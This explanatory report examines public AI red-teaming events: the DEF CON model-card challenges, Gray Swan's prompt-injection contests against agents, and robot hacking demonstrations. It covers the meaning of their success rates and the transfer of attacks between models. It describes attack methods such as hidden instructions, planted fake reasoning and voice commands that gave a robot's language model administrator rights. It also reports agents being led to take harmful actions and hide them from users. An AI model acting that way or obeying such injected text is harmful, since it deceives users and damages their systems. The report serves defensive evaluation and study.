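The AI Village acknowledged in its announcement of a later event, *Generative Red Team 3*, that the 2023 challenge "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". In August 2024 the organisers changed the task, asking participants to attack one open model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and to argue in a written report that it was systematically flawed. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), some of whom sat on the judging panel, report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

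A "flaw" at this event meant unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and scope stated in the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers made the card's claims too ambitious so that participants would have something to disprove.

CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by the research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer, gives the example of a model card claiming that the model will refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer doesn't contradict this claim, which allows for up to five in a hundred. If the claim is true, 20 independent questions should produce at most one bad answer on average, and the chance of four or more is under 2%. Four bad answers would therefore be evidence against the claim if the questions were a fair sample, but they may well not be, since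 the participant chooses them.

The reporting system dealt with part of this problem by logging every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. A report consisted of this data and an argument that it contradicted the model card. The judges then checked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it violated the documentation. They could reject a report, but they often sent it back with advice instead. Most reports failed the first check because the flaw was too minor. The most common reason for rejection was that the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure.

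Many of the hackers found this frustrating, because in ordinary security one working exploit counts as a finding, while the judges here wanted something closer to a small scientific paper. During the first day, the judges added $50 bounties for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 bounties for systematic failures. Participants then submitted large numbers of jailbreaks, which they could mass-produce, and by the evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. The number of successful reports at an event like this depends heavily on what the organisers pay for.

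The small payments kept people participating. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who began with single jailbreaks, argued with the judges, and eventually demonstrated systematic ways to get past the model's filter. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid out.

Shea-Blymyer also started with a jailbreak. He changed his approach after an organiser helped him see that the real target was the model card. The card didn't cover legal advice, so he asked OLMo about laws that don't exist, and the model described them as if they were real. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on each. The judges wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more and won the prize for the best single submission.

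The organisers responded by adding a warning about professional advice to the model card. McGregor and colleagues say this substantially reduces the likelihood that responsible users will repeat the known cases of lawyers filing invented citations. That seems optimistic, because the model hadn't changed and the warning helps only people who read it. McGregor and colleagues also disclose that other OLMo documentation already ruled out legal advice but wasn't shown to participants, so the winning flaw was partly a gap in the documentation used for the event. It was still worth finding, because a company choosing a model may have little besides documentation to go on.

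The judges also found, while reading reports, that the organisers had connected WildGuard, a separate model meant to filter harmful prompts and answers, more loosely than expected. When WildGuard flagged a prompt or answer, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter set-up would have inserted a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports reflected it directly or indirectly. Connecting the same two models differently would produce different results, so a report needs to describe the whole system that the participant attacked.

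The report format, which put into practice a proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee to extend coordinated disclosure from software vulnerabilities to flaws in AI models, has lasted beyond the event. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's outputs include figures on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. These figures help a developer decide what to repair first, but they are of little use unless the reporter also explains how they chose the prompts. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that draws on the DEF CON trial and was developed with 49 experts.

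### DEF CON in 2025 and 2026

At the 2024 event, participants tested OLMo against its model card. The organisers had assumed that the evaluations behind the card were sound, but found that faulty evaluations could give false assurance. The AI Village therefore announced a third Generative Red Team for DEF CON 2025, in which participants would look for gaps and errors in the evaluations themselves. The announcement also mentions an online version. The AI Village programme page links only to that announcement and lists no results.

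In August 2026 the AI Village programme had no Generative Red Team. The main competition was HalCTF, in which entrants build an autonomous agent that attacks the targets. This measures how well AI can hack prepared puzzles rather than how well an AI product resists attack. In a contest for novices, agents played Pokémon. The part of the programme most similar to the earlier events was a set of 34 research posters, many of them about prompt injection and other attacks on agents. Shea-Blymyer returned as co-author of a poster on improving red-teaming reports.

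### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues, who include DEF CON 2023 among six case studies, argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI is security theatre, meaning that it makes people feel safer without making them much safer. In all six cases, they write, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. But they complain that the goals are often vague, that crowds working under time limits choose easy targets, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone fixed what the testers found.

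The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event wanted to interest hackers in machine learning, inform policy and find flaws. It did well at the first, with about 2,500 people queuing before the doors opened. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the data also reached the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. By the organisers' account, the event failed to find unknown flaws. Whether it succeeded depends on which goal is meant, and headlines about thousands of hackers breaking AI suggest that the goal was to find flaws.

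The conversation counts support the point about easy targets, though ease may not be the only reason participants chose them. The card number and arithmetic tasks, both with high acceptance rates, attracted 23% of all conversations. False information about citizens' rights and overcorrection together attracted under 3%. A wrong answer about how to vote is surely more serious than a wrong sum, but it attracted about a sixth as many conversations. Extracting a card number and gaining administrator access look like ordinary hacking, which may also have appealed to a crowd of hackers.

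The critics are also right about repair, because the 2023 terms, as the AI Village describes them, set a date for disclosure but did not oblige developers to fix anything. Vendors at Pwn2Own face a deadline, but developers at DEF CON received a mass of anonymous conversations, and the AI Village later admitted that vendors found the format hard to use. In 2024 the developer's staff attended and changed the model card during the event. They also said that the reports would benefit the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard, but that statement doesn't show whether the flaws were fixed.

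Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, for which they interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. Their main objection is that the public can test only systems that companies have already built and has no say in what those companies build. They also think that typing prompts is too narrow, because red teams in other fields examine the organisation around a system as well. They still value public events as education about how these models fail. The 2024 format addresses their main objection slightly, since Shea-Blymyer challenged a use of the model in a report that led its developer to disclaim that use, although the model was already finished.

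### Does a crowd find what experts miss?

The organisers' best reply is that a large and varied group will think of harms that a small team of specialists won't. Developers have made the same case, including Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, who told CyberScoop that red-teaming at scale was something a company "just can't do internally". McGregor and colleagues argue that AI systems are tested on citizens themselves if there is no effective citizen testing.

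Some findings from 2023 fit this argument. Carlos Moreno, who leads a cultural nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an early Oklahoma politician. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist Jim Crow laws. Moreno was worried about students who turn to chatbots because their teachers avoid the subject. A security team in California probably would not have chosen to ask about Murray. Andreas Haupt, a German-speaking doctoral student, found that models stated falsehoods with more confidence in German than in English.

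But the event wasn't well designed to collect such findings. The organisers had written the 21 tasks beforehand, and five of them required participants to show the error using Wikipedia. This made grading manageable but favoured mistakes about well-documented subjects. Moreno's example is an omission, which no task clearly covered. The task on inconsistencies between languages drew 414 conversations, about 2% of the total. In 2024 the judges began to require reports in English because they struggled to grade those in Japanese and Korean, which removed one of the main advantages of a varied crowd.

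Later evidence from Singapore suggests this was a real loss. IMDA (2026), the country's media and technology regulator, describes a 2026 challenge in which getting a model to reveal protected information took more than an hour and 58 techniques in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. This is a single example, but an expert team without a Khmer speaker would have missed this weakness.

The participants were also less varied than their number suggests. Most of the 2024 submissions tried to get past the safety filter, and McGregor and colleagues say they could judge all the submissions partly because the hackers had such similar experience. The most useful report came from a policy researcher who knew how language models fail and had read about a lawyer's trouble with ChatGPT. He concluded that safety evaluations need subject experts, including lawyers for legal advice. This is stronger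 evidence for inviting people with different knowledge than for inviting thousands of people.

Having many participants helps when a failure is rare or when researchers want a large set of examples to study, but somebody has to judge the results. At Howard University, the AI Village kept up with the grading by using about one grader for every five participants. In 2024, when each report needed a small peer review, the event had less than a quarter as many participants as the year before.

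Neither DEF CON event shows whether the crowd did better than experts would have, because no expert team attacked the same models under the same conditions. An organiser could run that comparison fairly cheaply by giving both groups equal total hours, having judges grade the reports without knowing who wrote them, and counting the distinct flaws that only one group found.

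## What do the success rates from online prompt-attack contests measure?

Online contests keep a fuller record than the 2023 DEF CON challenge did. The platform logs every attempt, including failures, so the organisers can publish the percentage of attacks that succeed against each model. Gray Swan has run two large contests against AI agents this way, and AI developers now quote results based on them when they release a model. The rates are often reported to a tenth of a percentage point, but each one measures how often a particular group of participants succeeded under a particular set of rules. They are more useful for comparing how well models resist attacks than for predicting how often an attack would succeed elsewhere.

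### The two contests

The first contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, some not yet released, in 44 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and an attacker logged in as one patient had to get another patient's records. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and the attacker had to get it to charge $350. Participants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read. Participants succeeded about 62,000 times, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

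The later contest, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, covered only indirect prompt injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved an agent with tools for tasks such as email or shopping, 15 a coding agent, and eight an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. The organisers excluded four of these scenarios, used in a trial round, from the final results, so the figures for individual models cover at most 37. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

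This contest also required the attack to stay hidden. The agent had to take the harmful action and then write a final answer that gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, presents this as the contest's central question, because most users read only the final answer.

One or two automatic judges checked each submission. The "tool judge" is ordinary software that compares the agent's actions with the forbidden one, for instance by checking whether the agent called a certain tool with certain details. The "prompt judge" is a language model that reads the agent's final turn and scores it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which is always concealment. An attack passes if every score meets the threshold of 7. Most scenarios used both judges, seven used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt judge. The organisers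 chose the threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

The tool judge makes the low rates more believable. A judge that wrongly accepts one failed attack in 200 could by itself produce a success rate of 0.5%. Software that checks for a specific action is much less likely to make that mistake than a language model judge. In the 2025 contest, AI systems judged attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government AI institutes. Appeals should have corrected some wrongly rejected attacks, but participants had no reason to appeal when a failed attack was wrongly accepted.

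Prizes totaled $171,800 in the 2025 contest and $40,000 in the later one. The 2025 prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model. Gray Swan (2025) released the scenarios in four waves, so contestants had new chances to be first each week. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored both contests along with several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025.

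The developers also helped to shape the later contest. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about its design, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, as did employees of OpenAI and Meta. Attacks then succeeded least often against Anthropic's models. Gray Swan ran the contest, and hiding the models' names would have stopped participants from going easy on a favourite. The default model was effectively random, which helps because many people never change a default. Anonymity can't rule out a choice of scenarios that happened to suit one company's training, though nothing suggests that the result was rigged. Similar results from organisers without such sponsors would therefore be valuable.

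### Successes divided by what?

Participants in the later contest saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The first rate measures how often an attempt led to a confirmed success. The second mostly measures how often the judges agreed with a participant who thought the attack had worked, much like the acceptance rates from DEF CON in 2023. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which is the better choice. Using submissions would make the same data look more alarming, because the rate would be four times as high.

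The number of attempts depends on how the organisers count repeats. They removed exact duplicates, meaning the same text sent to the same model in the same scenario. Changing one comma creates a new attempt, but sending identical text ten times counts as one, even though the tenth copy may work where the first nine failed.

Published figures for the 2025 contest yield overall success rates from 3.4% to 12.7%. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by one of the organisers, gives one violation in 25 chats, or 4%. The paper's table of average success rates gives 12.7% overall, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The paper divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts, which may explain much of the gap. Averaging the rates of different scenarios without weighting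 them by the number of attempts could also have raised the figure.

The numerator also depends on the rules, and the concealment rule makes a large difference. By the tool judge's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also met the prompt judge's criteria, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 the second share was only 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its published rate. In the other cases its answer presumably gave something away. A user who sees a warning may be able to limit the damage, but the harmful action, such as deleting files, has still happened. If only harmful actions are counted, the gap between the two models shrinks from about seventeenfold to about eightfold.

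Another common measure is the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. It was 100% for every model in 2025. The 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations, so each received about 1,860 attempts on average. With that many tries, even a model that resists 99.5% of attacks in every scenario would almost certainly fail at least once in each. The measure shows that no model was immune, but not which was stronger, because they all got the same score.

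The later contest had fewer attempts per combination, and the measure again showed a difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios, while Opus 4.5 failed in 13 (35%).

### Why a low rate doesn't multiply neatly

As in the earlier example of an attack tried 392 times, a low success rate per attempt can still mean frequent failure. That calculation assumed that the tries were independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance over 100 tries is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. At Gemini's rate of 8.5%, it is 59% over ten tries.

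The contest data don't fit this formula, which people often use to turn a contest rate into a forecast. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly over the 37 scenarios. Under the formula, the chance that all 324 fail is 0.995³²⁴, or roughly 20%. Attackers should therefore have broken about 80% of the scenarios, or about 30, but they broke 13. A shortfall that large would be close to impossible if the attempts had been independent.

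Uneven effort explains at most part of the gap. If participants had made half of their attempts on five scenarios and spread the rest over the other 32, the formula would still predict about 24 broken scenarios.

The better explanation is that successes cluster. Some scenarios are much easier than others, and once a participant finds an attack that works, small variations on it will often work in the same scenario. The benchmark that Gray Swan built from the contest also supports this. It includes up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. About 60 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 (0.5% of 12,000 attempts), but the benchmark includes only 44, so some scenarios must have produced more than nine.

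If successes were clustered, with attacks working 5% of the time in one tenth of scenarios and never in the rest, the average rate would still be 0.5%. After 100 tries at each scenario, an attacker would almost certainly have broken the weak ones and none of the others, so the average chance of a break would be about 10%, far below the 39% that the formula gives. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, putting the average rate into the formula exaggerates the average chance of at least one success. The average rate also doesn't show the risk to a company whose product resembles one of the weak scenarios, which a persistent attacker would almost certainly break.

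But attackers can also learn, so their hundredth try may be better than their first. In the later contest, successes against most models rose roughly in proportion to attempts. A few models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to fail more often somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts against them. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had discovered an effective method and reused it.

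Tests that allow repeated tries show the same clustering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model, includes a benchmark made from 2025 contest attacks, which Gray Swan chose from those that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Given the first figure, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% after 100, which is far too high. Repetition helped the attackers a great deal at first, but all 100 attempts failed against more than a third of the targets.

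The same card reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. Against Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent without extended reasoning, Shade succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, 200 attempts would have succeeded 75% of the time, even without refinement.

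### Attacks that work on other models

An attack developed against one model may also work on another, which is called transfer. To measure it, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all 13 of the contest's models and two others. They left out the attacks that needed screenshots when testing models that can't read images.

Attacks transferred much better from more robust models to less robust ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they still worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. Even attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4, which are fairly robust, worked on Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of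 the time. CAISI also highlights this pattern in its summary of the results.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training must exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions, and so works on many models. That may be right, but a simpler explanation for the same pattern is that an attack that beats a well-defended model will usually beat a less well-defended one. Participants may also have developed some of these attacks on weaker models before trying them on Opus 4.5. Such an attack would count as transferring from Opus, although it had actually transferred to Opus. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing between models may have inflated the transfer figures.

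Whatever the cause, someone who has spent weeks finding an attack that beats the best model can expect it to work on many weaker, cheaper models too. A company that uses two suppliers gains less protection than it might expect, because the same attack may work on both models. The 2025 paper also warns about such correlated failures.

The talk about the 2025 contest goes further, putting the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model, and claiming that an injection that works in the wild "probably affects your agent deployment as well". Those percentages don't support "probably", since even the highest is only an even chance. They also come from attacks that had already succeeded somewhere, and such attacks are much stronger than a typical attempt.

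Many of the attacks failed when they were run again, even on the model they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The contest had tested each attack only once, so some of its successes were partly luck, and some of its failures would have succeeded on another try. Over thousands of attempts these errors may roughly cancel out in the overall success rate, but they make the count of distinct working attacks unreliable.

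### Fifty people did most of the work

A contest's success rate can depend largely on a few participants, even when hundreds take part. In one contest with 464 participants, the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that told the model it was inside a simulation, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, several models might have looked noticeably safer.

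The concentration also makes the published margins of error too narrow. For agents with tools, the paper gives a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow makes sense only if each attempt is independent evidence. Because a few dozen people were repeating variations of their favourite methods, there is much less independent evidence than there are attempts. A second contest with different experts could easily produce a rate well outside that range.

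Unequal effort is a bigger problem when some models receive more of it than others. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the differences in success rate reflect the models themselves, because most models attracted between 130 and 160 different attackers and those with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. But the number of attackers is weak evidence of equal effort when 50 people did most of the attacking, since they may have spent more time and skill on some models than on others. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600.

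Skilled attackers' choice of targets could have distorted the comparison between models in either direction. A prize for the most successes encourages them to attack weak models, which would exaggerate the gap between weak and strong ones. Attackers who prefer a challenge, or want a prize for breaking a model first, may concentrate on the strongest models, making those look weaker than they are.

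Attack success rates can also depend on when a model joins the contest. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 contest, after participants had had weeks to practise on other models. The paper warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. GPT-5.1 likewise joined the later contest only for the second main wave.

### Are the rates an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues have good reasons for calling their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. The organisers gave participants inside knowledge of each scenario and asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally inspect a model's inputs and outputs, advantages that a criminal emailing a stranger's assistant does not have.

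Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The organisers turned it off so that models with the feature wouldn't have an advantage, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning often helps models resist attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks, Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 as a computer-use agent, Shade's success rate after 200 attempts was 28.6% without reasoning and zero with it.

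However, the 2025 paper found only a marginal benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none for o3-mini. It is also unclear how attackers would adapt. The most successful method in the later contest was to plant fake reasoning that the model would treat as its own, and nobody yet knows whether that works as well on a model that does its own reasoning.

Other conditions made the rates too low to serve as an upper bound on what a capable attacker could do. The two main waves lasted two weeks in total, and successes were still arriving at a steady pace when they ended. Attacks that caused harm openly didn't count. Most importantly, the published rate is an average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' guesses and experts' early experiments, so it can't be an upper bound for an expert who arrives with an attack that already works.

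The results for Opus 4.5 alone show how much depends on the attacker.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts in the later contest | Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% |
| Contest attacks that had beaten at least one model, run again | Dziemian and colleagues | 2.5% |
| Selected attacks from the 2025 contest, one attempt | The Decoder | 4.7% |
| The same, 100 attempts | The Decoder | 63% |
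| Shade, coding tasks without reasoning, one attempt | Anthropic | 0.7% |
| The same, 200 attempts | Anthropic | 17.5% |

These tests use different scenarios, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But an attacker who starts with a few strong attacks clearly succeeds much more than 0.5% of the time. Anthropic also writes in the card that it expects determined attackers with enough time to succeed more often than the benchmark shows.

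The contest's success rate is a reasonable upper bound for an ordinary attacker who gets one try, knows little about the agent and can't follow up. For a patient expert, it is closer to a lower bound, because it shows only what people managed in two weeks.

### How developers reuse the attacks

The contests have continued. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now lists 19 Arena challenges and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, which supply attacks for its benchmarks. Dziemian and colleagues had promised quarterly updates, and by September 2026 the indirect prompt injection benchmark used attacks from the first two quarters of the year.

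Anthropic's 2026 system cards report results on this benchmark. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Claude Opus 5 did better in July, according to figures from its *System Card* (2026) that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time after one attempt and 20.0% after 15. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 15 would have been about 38%, so successes against newer models still cluster.

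In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a 4.8% success rate for attacks on Opus 5 after 15 attempts, more than double the July result. The test had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also now kept its standard blocking filters on, and these sometimes passed a request to an older Claude model. That should not have raised the rate much, since the attacks succeeded about as often on Fable 5.1 itself as on its substitute. The new scenarios and attacks are the more likely cause. Because the tests differed, the July figure for one model is not directly comparable with the September figure for another.

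Reusing old attacks creates another bias, which Anthropic explains in the September card. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models in front of them, so a model targeted in a contest usually does worse on the resulting benchmark than one that wasn't. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for targeted models. This correction is sensible, but the benchmark then tests newer models with attacks designed for older ones. Gray Swan also gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models. A developer could train its next model to resist those attacks, which might improve the model's score more than its security.

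Anthropic warns in the same card that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its results for Fable 5.1 illustrate this. On the benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 0.3% of the time. Anthropic also used Shade, which Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade broke Fable 5.1 in 31 of the 40, and in 18 when Anthropic's extra prompt-injection detectors were on. The results don't conflict, because the scenarios and number of attempts differ, but a customer who saw only the benchmark result would have a very different impression of the model.

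### Which comparisons hold up?

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the success rates themselves, because many of the problems affect every model in a contest. The attackers' extra knowledge probably raised the success rate against all of them, and the one-turn limit probably lowered it. If such conditions change all the rates by a similar proportion, the models' ranking stays the same.

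The broad ranking of models also stayed similar across several changes of method. In the later contest, it remained largely stable as attempts accumulated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks, Claude models were still the most robust, followed by the GPT models and Grok 4, with most of the others well below. Attackers also succeeded least often against Claude models in 2025, when the scenarios were different and the crowd was larger. General ability doesn't fully explain the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

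Finer distinctions between models are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last by a wide margin in the contest, but when the attacks were run again it failed 45% of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Much of its poor contest result came from the computer-use scenarios, where attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign can't read images and weren't tested on those scenarios, so their overall rates don't include them. Small gaps near the top also mean little. Attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, but only Haiku had reasoning switched on.

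Even a clear ranking of models can reverse when the attacker changes. In the September card, Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 on the contest-based benchmark, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts is 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 does much worse against Shade on coding tasks, where 9.26% of attempts succeed, compared with 2.68% for Opus 5 with reasoning on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports. Consistent results like these are more persuasive than the best result on a single test. A company choosing between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reasonably have relied on the contest, but one choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 as a coding agent would need to test attacks on both in its own set-up.

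## What do robot hacking challenges show?

A successful attack on a chatbot or coding agent does damage through text and software, but a hacked robot can also hit somebody. At robot hacking events, researchers have taken over robots that anyone can buy, and one punched a mannequin on stage. The events don't show how often criminals hack robots, or how likely an attack is to injure anyone.

### Ways into a robot

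Researchers have broken into the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, in several ways. heise online's *39C3* describes a talk in December 2025 by three researchers from Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai. They said over 50,000 G1s had been sold.

One way to attack a robot is through the radio link to its handheld controller. On the G1, this link had no encryption and only weak checks on who was sending commands, so the researchers could steer a robot they had never touched. Unitree said it could fix the flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so robots already sold will presumably keep it.

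Many robots also take commands through the maker's cloud service, where one mistake can expose a whole fleet. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who extracted a digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card, from a Shark robot vacuum. He used it to control a second vacuum he owned, and its permissions would also have let him command other people's vacuums in the same cloud region. Cloud flaws can affect the most robots and still be among the easiest to repair. SharkNinja fixed this one on its own servers in July 2026, and owners had nothing to install.

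Embedded software, or firmware, runs on the robot's own chips and controls its motors. The Darknavy team spent two weeks getting past the protection around the G1's motion software. They then unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on the cheaper model and made a robot throw hard punches at a test dummy in response to a codeword.

An attacker can also change what the robot sees without touching its software. VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* summarises two academic studies of the models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. In one, a printed-looking patch in the camera's view cut a model's success at its tasks to zero. In the other, a single altered image made a model stop responding to instructions. A robot that freezes while helping someone out of bed could injure them.

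Finally, some robots use a language model to interpret spoken requests. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, companies have connected ChatGPT to Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot and Unitree's Go2, among others. The G1 also uses ChatGPT, and the Darknavy researchers found sentences that made the model run system commands with full administrator rights. The more basic mistake was giving a voice assistant those rights at all, though better training might have made the model refuse. Qu writes in *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of the Darknavy talk, that the team combined this attack with a cloud flaw to gain complete control of internet-connected Unitree robots.

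### What the contestants attacked

Three recent events used very different targets.

| Event | Target | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| VicOne's contest at DEF CON 34, August 2026 | Prepared puzzles on simulated robots | None possible; the robots moved only in simulation |
| GEEKCon, Shanghai, 2025 | Unitree humanoids, a commercial product | Shown on a mannequin |
| Pwn2Own Automotive, January 2026 | On the final day, car entertainment units and vehicle chargers as sold | Not shown; any injury is inferred |

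### Simulated robots at DEF CON 34

VicOne built its contest around a "digital twin", a simulation designed to match a real machine. The simulation modelled two small robots, Reachy Mini Lite and LeKiwi, which has an arm on a moving base. VicOne gave each team its own isolated copy, so nobody could damage a real robot or interfere with another team. The puzzles covered manipulated language models, tampered-with control models, misleading images, cloud services, firmware, and the messages that robot components send each other.

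VicOne (2026) reports that 16 teams recorded 25 solves in a contest with room for 80 teams. It doesn't give the number of challenges or failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a solve rate from these figures. Contestants solved nearly every core challenge at least once, but one advanced challenge, which combined cryptography with firmware flaws, remained unsolved. It may have been very hard, or few teams may have had the right specialist and enough time during a four-day convention.

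VicOne concludes that risks to a robot's behaviour can arise at several layers of its software and hardware. The contest was almost bound to support this conclusion, because VicOne had put a weakness in each of those layers for the teams to find. The teams' solutions show that people who hadn't built the puzzles could find the weaknesses and use them to change what a simulated robot did. Since VicOne modelled the puzzles on real security problems, this is fair evidence that such classes of attack are workable, but not that real Reachy Mini robots have any of the flaws.

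A big advantage of simulations over stage demonstrations is that researchers can run the same attack a thousand times, varying the robot's position or task, and report how often it leads to a dangerous movement. For that number to mean much, they would have to check the simulation against the real machine, including its emergency stop.

VicOne also had a commercial interest in the results. It published them on the last day of DEF CON in a press release for a free add-on to NVIDIA's robot simulator, and the release also advertises VicOne's paid testing product. The company is a subsidiary of Trend Micro, the organiser of Pwn2Own. The Robot Report, a trade publication, attributes its account of the findings to VicOne, so there is little independent evidence about how the contest went.

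### The punch in Shanghai

GEEKCon is a security contest at which researchers demonstrate attacks on commercial products. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) gives the fullest account of the robot demonstration in Shanghai. Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu of Darknavy took over an internet-connected Unitree humanoid, which costs about $14,200, by speaking to it. They used it to compromise a second, offline robot in under three minutes. On their command, a hacked robot then walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

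The account is second-hand, and Fanatical Futurist's claim that the attack spread by NFC looks wrong. NFC, the technology in contactless payment cards, works over only a few centimetres. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, which quotes another outlet, mentions only short-range wireless. Qu's abstract lists Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and a longer-range radio system called LoRa, and calls them "near-field radios", so "NFC" may be a misunderstanding of that phrase.

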